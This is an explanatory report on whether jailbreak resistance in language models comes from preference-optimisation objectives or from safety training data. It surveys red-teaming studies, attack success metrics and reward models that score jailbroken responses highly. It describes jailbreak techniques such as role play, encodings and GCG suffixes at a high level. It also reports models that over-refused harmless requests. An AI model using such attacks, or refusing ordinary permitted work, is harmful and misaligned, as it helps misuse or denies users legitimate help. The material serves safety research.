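# Does preference optimisation make language models resist jailbreaks, or does its training data?

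## What preference optimisation changes, and how its effect can be separated from the data's

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. For a given prompt, a person or another model has picked one response over another, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a simpler stage in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Models trained with both are often harder to jailbreak (manipulate into giving help they would otherwise refuse) than those trained with SFT alone.

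Preference optimisation changes the objective (the quantity that training minimises or maximises), but it normally also introduces prompts and responses that the SFT model never saw. These may well include jailbreak attempts paired with refusals. If the resulting model resists jailbreaks better, the cause could be the new objective, the new examples or both. Separating their effects requires being precise about what each training stage does.

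### From pretraining to preferences

Every training stage adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a model that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. In pretraining, the developer adjusts $\theta$ until the model predicts a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, as well as it can. The pretrained model can continue nearly any text, including harmful text, but predicting web pages is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this mismatch, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

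Their first step was SFT. Contractors supplied model answers for about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the example response; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the minus sign makes the loss high when the model gives the example response a low probability. Developers usually compute the loss on the response tokens only, with the prompt as context (*WildTrace*, 2026). The loss contains a right answer for each prompt and no wrong one. Since probabilities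 sum to one, raising the probability of the example must lower the probability of other responses, but the formula does not distinguish a differently worded refusal from a harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in the wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and broke the rankings into preference pairs: one prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. They then trained a reward model, a second network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ that gives any response a numerical score. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, its loss is

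$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is now the set of pairs and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

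$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates to prompts from a set $D_x$. The second term penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is normally the SFT model from which this stage began. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange responses that the reward model scores highly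 only because it was not trained to assess them. Ouyang and colleagues added another term, which rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well.

Nothing in this objective refers to harm. When collecting InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness even if a user asked for something potentially harmful. They prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. RLHF teaches refusal to the extent that the preference data ranks refusals above other responses, which is a reason to be wary of crediting the algorithm.

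Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective for a reward $r$ has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned round, the equation gives the reward in terms of the model, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share that last quantity, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Write $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss then gives

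$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The other symbols are defined as before. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, but the loss depends only on the gap between their log-ratios and falls as that gap widens in favour of the chosen response. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. An SFT loss on the same chosen response would rise in that case.

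### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success rates

A refusal is a response that declines a request, and a plain harmful request is one that a safety-trained model should refuse, stated directly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt to try to get an on-topic response to the original, forbidden one. A model can refuse plain harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They report in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that it blocked every plain harmful request, but their attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. In July, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while the other two fell to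 reusable jailbreaks that cost under 300 dollars to find. Such comparisons cover whole products, which may have filters and monitors around the model, so we cannot tell from them which part of the training helped.

To put a number on robustness, researchers run an attack on a list of harmful requests and pass the responses to a judge: a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge scores as having obtained harmful help, so lower is safer. If the attacker has several tries at each request, a common convention counts the request as lost when any one of them works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this version as

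$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big]$$

with $n$ requests $q_i$, at most $K$ attempts on each, $y_{i,t}$ for the model's response to request $i$ on attempt $t$, and $J$ for the judge's verdict, 1 meaning success. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

Both $K$ and $J$ can obscure a real difference between models. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, because $1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.6$. Nguyen and colleagues scored one translation-based attack with two different judges. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. Of 50 responses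 they checked by hand, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs support a conclusion about relative safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Comparing SFT with DPO therefore requires at least the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge. Even the same judge can favour one model. If the DPO model has learned to decline in unusual wording, a phrase-matching judge will count its refusals as successful attacks. A model that refuses everything will also have a low ASR. Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks they tried, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format. An ASR should therefore be reported with a measure of over-refusal.

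### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and each points to a different suspect.

The first is competing objectives. A safety-trained model has learned to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt on which the first two conflict with the third. Wei and colleagues write that the root cause of this failure is "likely the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size". Their evidence is InstructGPT's RLHF objective, which includes a trade-off between safety and the model's earlier behaviour because its KL penalty and pretraining term both reward staying close to what the model was before.

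The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training never covered. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely understand requests written in a certain text encoding, and 3% of them obtained harmful help. The more capable GPT-4 could read the encoding, and 34% of the requests succeeded. Here the suspected cause is the data, specifically its adversarial prompt coverage, meaning how much of the range of jailbreaks a model may meet is represented in its training prompts. The role-play result also fits this explanation. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and those attacks failed every time, but some other attack worked for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test.

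Wei and colleagues blame the first failure, competing objectives, on RLHF's own objective, so their argument gives no reason to expect RLHF to beat SFT. Defending preference optimisation would take a further argument, perhaps that a loss which directly compares refusal with compliance resolves the conflict more firmly than imitation can. Competing objectives can also be explained in terms of data. Training prompts in which an instruction conflicts with safety, with a refusal as the target, can show the model that safety should take priority, whatever the training objective.

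The 2023 experiments could not settle the question either, because Wei and colleagues attacked proprietary models whose training they could not inspect or alter. They described their confirmation as indirect and called for open replications. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still presented the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

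### What "the data" consists of

"The data" is too broad to treat as a single cause, because a safety dataset for preference optimisation has four parts that an experimenter could change one at a time. The first is the harmful prompts, which are plain requests and can vary in number and subject. The second is the adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests with a jailbreak around them. The other two are the chosen response to each prompt, usually a refusal, and the rejected response, which usually complies to some degree. Who or what wrote these responses also matters.

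Published recipes differ in all four. *QA-LIGN* (2025) trained its DPO baseline on about 1,600 prompts, all plain harmful requests, with chosen responses from a safety-tuned Llama model and rejected responses from an uncensored version of that model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) took rejected responses from its own SFT model. For chosen responses, it compared human-written refusals with refusals the SFT model wrote when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told it to decline, and it adopted the model-written ones. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used jailbreaks as prompts, with the model's answer to the same request without the jailbreak as the chosen response and its answer to the jailbreak as the rejected one. All three recipes count as safety training with DPO, but the third trains the model on jailbreaks and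 the first does not, so a difference in ASR between their models would reveal little about DPO.

In an ordinary pipeline such as InstructGPT's, the data can change along with the training method, so comparing the finished model with its SFT baseline measures their combined effect. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning stage 31,000. The reinforcement learning prompts all came from users of OpenAI's interface, while the first two sets included prompts that contractors wrote. People wrote the SFT responses, whereas the later stages used text from the models themselves, and training on a model's own samples (on-policy data) may have effects of its own.

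### The problem of the rejected response

Suppose an experimenter removes those differences by training one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO, using the same prompts and chosen responses. The DPO copy still gets extra information, because DPO also trains on a second response to each prompt, labelled as rejected. Any advantage it shows could therefore come from the form of the loss or from that extra information.

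Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but on summaries of forum posts rather than safety. They took one SFT model and trained it further, either with DPO on preference pairs or with SFT on only the chosen responses, a baseline they call Preferred-FT. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, while Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the model it started from. So, at least for summaries, DPO on pairs can produce gains that SFT on the chosen responses does not. The result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the contrast in the loss and how much from the content of the rejected texts.

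In mathematics, SFT seems to benefit from training on wrong responses as well as right ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, revisited the belief that reinforcement learning generalises to new kinds of reasoning problem while SFT does not. When both methods used the same prompts, SFT did generalise less well, but reinforcement learning had used eight responses to each prompt and SFT only one. When Hou and colleagues matched the total number of responses, at about 138,000, SFT generalised about as well, so the effect that others had credited to the objective came largely from the data. Roughly 98,000 of those responses had wrong final answers, yet they still seem to have helped, possibly because a failed solution contains sound intermediate steps. Training SFT on rejected responses doesn't work for safety data, because the rejected response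 is the harmful answer and a model that imitates it learns to comply.

Another option is to add a penalty on the rejected response to SFT. Rafailov and colleagues included such a baseline, called unlikelihood training, which maximises the probability of the chosen response and minimises that of the rejected one. This method uses the same information as DPO, but by this report's definitions it is a form of preference optimisation rather than SFT.

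The mathematics does single out one case in which the problem goes away. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO ends up if training reaches its optimum and if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

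SFT on the chosen responses has $\pi_w$ as its optimum. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so that $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the right-hand side also reduces to $\pi_w$. The rejected responses then add nothing that the reference model did not already contain, and the two objectives have the same optimum.

Practice differs from that case, first in the value of $\beta$. In an invented example, the reference model refuses a prompt half the time, the chosen responses are refusals 60% of the time, and the rejected responses come from the reference model. SFT on the chosen responses trains towards a 60% refusal rate, as does DPO with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the exponent becomes 10 and DPO trains towards about 98%. The objective alone can therefore make a large difference on identical pairs. Real safety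 pairs tend to be more lopsided. If the chosen response is always a refusal and the rejected one always compliance, both objectives push towards refusing every training prompt, so they differ little on those prompts. Any difference in robustness must then come from how far the refusals generalise to prompts outside the training set, which the formula does not cover.

Researchers disagree about how much models learn from rejected responses in practice. Pan and colleagues found that DPO's results changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected responses, but improved steadily when they raised the quality of the chosen ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports, in some tension with this, that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are weak, so the difference between the responses in a pair must itself provide a training signal. Both findings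 concern the quality of responses in general and may not hold for teaching a model when to refuse.

Comparing two preference methods avoids the difficulty, since both can use both responses in each preference pair. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models on the same data with DPO and with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and PPO scored 2.3 points higher on safety on average. This isolates the algorithm's effect reasonably well, but the comparison doesn't include SFT.

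### A two-by-two design

Researchers can separate the effects of the objective and the data by testing every combination of the two. For example, they could train four copies of one model, two with SFT and two with DPO. In each pair, one copy would train only on plain harmful prompts, and the other would also train on adversarial prompts. They would then test all four on the same jailbreaks, with the same judge. The figures below are invented.

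| ASR (invented figures) | Plain harmful prompts only | Adversarial prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% | 12% |
| DPO | 34% | 8% |

The first model (SFT on plain prompts) and the last (DPO with adversarial prompts) differ in both training method and prompts. A developer who had built only these two would see the ASR fall from 40% to 8%, and could easily attribute the whole 32-percentage-point drop to preference optimisation.

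The other two cells show that this is wrong. Changing the objective first lowers the ASR by 6 points, from 40% to 34%, and adding the adversarial prompts then lowers it by another 26, to 8%. In the reverse order, adding the prompts lowers it by 28 points, from 40% to 12%, and changing the objective lowers it by the remaining 4. The data accounts for most of the 32-point drop in either order, but the objective has no single share, because its effect depends on which prompts are already in the training set.

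Medical researchers face this issue when they test two treatments in one trial. According to *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, they should state whether a reported effect holds with or without the other treatment. Averaging the effect over both cases relies on the two treatments not interacting, according to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, and the bias grows with the interaction. Here, averaging would give an effect of 5 points for the objective and 27 for the data. The interaction in the invented table is only 2 points, but it could be much larger in reality, for instance if DPO helped only when the data included adversarial prompts.

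Even the direction of an interaction depends on whether reductions are measured in percentage points or as proportions. DPO lowers the jailbreak success rate from 40% to 34% with plain prompts and from 12% to 8% with adversarial prompts. The reduction is larger with plain prompts in percentage points (6 against 4), but proportionally larger with adversarial prompts (a third against 15%). A paper that reports only percentage points and one that reports only relative reductions could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same four models.

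The DPO row still includes the rejected responses and the SFT row does not, so the 6 points and the 4 points both combine the effect of the DPO loss with that of anything the model learned from those responses. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to keep DPO and change the pairs.

Detecting small effects also requires large tests. If each cell is based on 100 requests, the difference between 12% and 8% is four requests, and its standard error is slightly more than 4 points when the two cells are treated as independent samples. The objective's effect in that column would be indistinguishable from chance, while the 28-point effect of the adversarial prompts would be clearly distinguishable.

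## The first RLHF models that resisted attack, and what their reward models had learned

The belief that preference training protects models from attack owes much to two papers from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RLHF to train assistants meant to be useful and safe. Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had crowdworkers attack such models and reported that larger RLHF models were harder to attack. Neither paper compared RLHF with SFT on the same safety data, so neither could show that RLHF protects models better than SFT does. Both still contain a good deal of evidence about what the preference data contributed.

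### RLHF with and without harmlessness data

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In both, crowdworkers talked to a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. For the helpfulness set, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, they did red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures, and picked the more harmful response, which training then treated as the rejected one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Reinforcement learning reused the prompts from both sets, so it covered the workers' attacks as well as their ordinary requests.

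Some of the RLHF models were trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone. Bai and colleagues describe these as "far easier to red-team" than the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Since both kinds of model had RLHF, the harmlessness data must account for most of the difference.

The balance between helpfulness and red-teaming prompts also mattered. Earlier in the project, many RLHF models gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues suspected that a blanket refusal was an easy way to score well on red-teaming prompts. They partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

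*Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, also found that the RLHF model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was more harmful than the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It added a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safety data, which a helpfulness-only RLHF model produced by criticising and revising its own responses to red-teaming prompts. The SFT model was less harmful than the helpfulness-only RLHF model, so SFT with safety data worked better than preference optimisation without it. The RLHF model trained on both kinds of comparison was less harmful still, which could be due to its training objective or its different data.

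### One reward model used in two ways

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on four types of model. Each type came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Model type | How it produced its responses | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one example conversation in its prompt | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same, with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
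| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 responses and a reward model picked the best two | 3,981 |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well on the same reward model | 7,871 |

An attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make the assistant behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two responses and continued with the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues assigned the models at random and did not tell the workers which one they faced. The reward model was trained on the workers' choices in attacks on the largest prompted model, which is why that type of model received so many attacks.

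The results depend on the measure. By the workers' own ratings, rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, the prompted model was no safer than the plain one, and attack success showed no clear trend with model size. But by the reward model's score for the worst response in each conversation, the RLHF models improved steadily with size while the other three types stayed flat. At 52 billion parameters, RLHF matched rejection sampling on this score.

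The paper's main finding about scale therefore depends on the score that RLHF had trained the models to maximise. A larger model might only have become better at satisfying the reward model. The human ratings are a more independent check, but they are noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure.

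The comparison between rejection sampling and RLHF is more informative than the trend. Both methods started from the prompted model and used the same reward model, and hence the same human judgements. RLHF used those judgements to change the model's parameters, while rejection sampling used them only to filter its responses. Yet rejection sampling resisted attack at least as well at every model size.

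Filtering can make safe responses much more common without changing the model. Suppose that the prompted model responds safely to some attack 20% of the time. A worker who sees two unfiltered responses will get two safe ones 4% of the time. If a perfect reward model picks the best two of 16 independent responses, both will be safe 86% of the time. Bai and colleagues had already wondered whether RLHF works in a similar way, by concentrating a model on behaviour it was already capable of.

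The comparison therefore isolates the effect of training on the judgements rather than filtering with them, and Ganguli and colleagues found no advantage for training. Rejection sampling did use more compute at run time, since it needed 16 attempts and a second network for every response. Its responses also tended to be evasive, which may explain part of its success. Because both methods used the same data, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a preference objective from that of preference data. An SFT model trained on the filtered responses would have come closer to separating them.

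The test also favoured models trained on these data, because the same pool of crowdworkers wrote both the training and the test attacks. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of all the attacks. When Ganguli and colleagues attacked the RLHF model themselves, they found that it would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, a weakness that does not appear in the released dataset. This weakness, like Claude v1.3's later resistance to role play, is what one would expect if robustness is limited by the range of attacks in the training data. RLHF did not make up for the missing attacks.

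### Llama 2

In *Llama 2*, the paper on Meta's family of open-weight models of the same name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also suggest that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts". They cite Bai and colleagues, although that project had no SFT stage like Meta's to compare with RLHF. None of the experiments in *Llama 2* tests the claim directly.

Annotators wrote adversarial prompts for Meta's safety data on three groups of topics: crime, hateful or otherwise harmful activities, and advice that requires a qualification, such as medical advice. Meta also told them to vary the style of attack, using psychological manipulation, false premises, misspellings, metaphor, role play and languages other than English. Meta used such prompts in both SFT and RLHF. It collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations for SFT before switching entirely to RLHF, partly because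 the model's safe responses were already more detailed than the average annotator's.

For RLHF, annotators wrote a prompt, compared two responses from the model and chose the safer one. The chosen response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of these comparisons. Both responses were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. The reward model could learn only finer distinctions than safe versus unsafe from these last two groups.

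Meta's "RLHF" also included something close to SFT. Through most of the project, Touvron and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce it. Preferences determined the choice of examples, but the training itself resembled ordinary imitation. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these examples, and the smaller models learned from them. The final versions added reinforcement learning with PPO. Because the process combined different training objectives, a safer chat model at the end is weak evidence for any one of them.

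In one of two experiments on training data, Touvron and colleagues compared an intermediate model whose RLHF stage had included adversarial prompts with one whose RLHF stage had not. The model trained with adversarial prompts scored higher on Meta's safety reward model, particularly for responses that had scored close to zero, and kept its helpfulness scores. This supports a role for adversarial prompts within RLHF, which later experiments tested under tighter control.

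The other experiment varied the amount of safety data. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share rose, the average safety score improved and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Over-refusal increased but remained rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05% with all the safety data. It was much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous.

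It is not entirely clear which objective this second experiment used. The paper describes it as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but gives the recipe from the SFT section, which fine-tunes the pretrained model for two passes through the data. Meta had collected only 27,540 annotations for SFT, so most of the roughly one million examples presumably came from elsewhere. If the recipe is accurate, the experiment shows that more safety data improves safety under imitation alone.

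Touvron and colleagues measured safety in both experiments with Meta's own reward model, so neither result is an attack success rate. Meta separately tracked human attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model. Over several rounds of red teaming, the average number of successful attack prompts each tester wrote per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. However, Meta added the attacks from each round to the training data, so the data covered more attacks as the model improved.

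A recent test confirms that the finished model resists at least one attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat model with GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request. A human annotator counted 4.2% of the 520 responses as successes, against 5.0% for a newer Llama 3 model. Automated judges of the same responses disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Success rates were at least 58 percentage points higher when Wan and colleagues instead suppressed a component of the models' internal activity linked to refusal. Because the test used finished models, it cannot show which training stage produced the resistance to GCG.

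### Hidden context

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Bai and colleagues had found that a reward model trained on only one of their two sets of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how a single reward model trained on both sets reconciles them, and why the result can leave a language model vulnerable to jailbreaks.

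They start from hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model is trained only on users' choices, so it learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grant, even though the information matters to the students who need it. In Anthropic's data, the hidden context is whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The reward model is trained on which response won, with no label for the criterion the worker used.

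Let $a$ and $b$ be two responses and $z$ the hidden context. $O(a,b,z)$ equals 1 if a judge in context $z$ prefers $a$, 0 if the judge prefers $b$, and ½ if the judge is indifferent. The chance that $a$ wins a comparison is the average of this quantity over the contexts, and the Borda count of $a$ is its average chance of winning against every response in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big], \qquad \text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

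Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible reward model, trained with the standard loss on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of responses, ranks responses by their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it.

The rule's weakness is that it counts wins without weighing how much each one matters. In an invented example, a jailbreak has three possible responses: a full harmful answer, a partial harmful answer and a refusal. Judges of helpfulness rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. Judges of harmlessness prefer the refusal and consider the two answers equally bad. The table gives the Borda counts if half of the judgements are of each kind.

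| Response | Helpfulness judges only | Harmlessness judges only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Partial harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Refusal | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The full harmful answer ranks first overall. It ties with the refusal in direct comparisons, because each kind of judge prefers a different one, and it takes the lead because it beats the partial answer on helpfulness. Making the harm ten times worse would not change any of these numbers, because comparisons record only the winner. If the harm kept growing, an average of the judges' actual utilities would eventually put the refusal first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from such comparisons.

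This makes Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives more precise. When a jailbreak puts helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict, a reward model that has averaged the two may score the helpful response higher than the harmless one.

### Testing reward models on jailbroken responses

To see whether this happens in practice, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B into reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. They tested these on ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreak prompts that Wei and colleagues had collected. They kept only the prompts on which one chatbot had responded safely and the other had been jailbroken, which left 187 pairs of responses. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the jailbroken response higher. Random guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

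With the standard loss, the reward model trained on helpfulness judgements preferred the jailbroken response in 98 of the 187 pairs (52.4%). The one trained on harmlessness judgements did so in 7 pairs (3.7%). The loss and the starting model were the same, so the data explains the difference of nearly 49 percentage points. On ordinary requests, however, the safer reward model was no better than chance at identifying the response people had found more helpful. It was right 49.5% of the time, against 72.6% for the one trained on helpfulness. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement was right 68.2% of the time, but it preferred the jailbroken response in 25.1% of the pairs.

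That last figure comes from data that Siththaranjan and colleagues had altered to bring out the problem. In Anthropic's original data, the prompts indicated which standard applied, because the helpfulness set consisted mostly of ordinary requests and the harmlessness set mostly of attacks. Reward models trained on both sets learned to tell the prompts apart and apply the appropriate standard to each. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other criterion. Anthropic's own reward models may therefore have been less vulnerable than the 25.1% suggests. They may still have been vulnerable, though, since many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, and a reward model that recognises attacks by their appearance could then apply the wrong standard.

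The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. If judges preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

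where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The fraction compares the gap between the averages with the combined spread, so the model can account for inconsistent judgements by widening the spread. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores and can represent ranges of other shapes, such as one with a peak at each end.

The spread reflects the conflict between the two criteria. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between the responses' average scores explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness and 77% after training on harmlessness. The share fell to 53% after training on the combined data, although that data had no labels showing which criterion applied.

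A developer can then use the spread to make the reward risk-averse, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range, here at the value it has only a 1% chance of falling below. With a normal distribution that is about $\mu - 2.33s$, so disagreement greatly lowers a response's score. One jailbreak in the test asked for an encyclopaedia-style article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The jailbroken response had a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider range, and the risk-averse score favoured the refusal.

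| Reward model, trained on both kinds of judgement | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Within each version, the comparisons and the trained reward model stay the same, and only the way of turning the model's output into a score changes. This change cuts the jailbreak rate by about 10 points in the mean-and-variance version and 19 in the categorical one, with little or no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The gains over the standard reward model are smaller, at about 5 and 12 points, because both distributional models do slightly worse than the standard one when judged by their averages. The 5-point gain is only nine pairs out of 187 and could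 easily be chance, while the 12-point gain is 22 pairs and harder to dismiss as chance.

Using the cautious score as the reward would change what reinforcement learning maximises without changing the comparisons. The result is therefore some evidence that the objective can matter when the data is fixed, though changing the objective has a much smaller effect here than switching from helpfulness to harmlessness judgements.

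All of these rates describe reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected that training a chat model on a reward model that prefers jailbroken responses would make it produce such responses, but they did not train a chat model. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), which reused their jailbreak test and one of their reward models, also scored existing pairs of responses.

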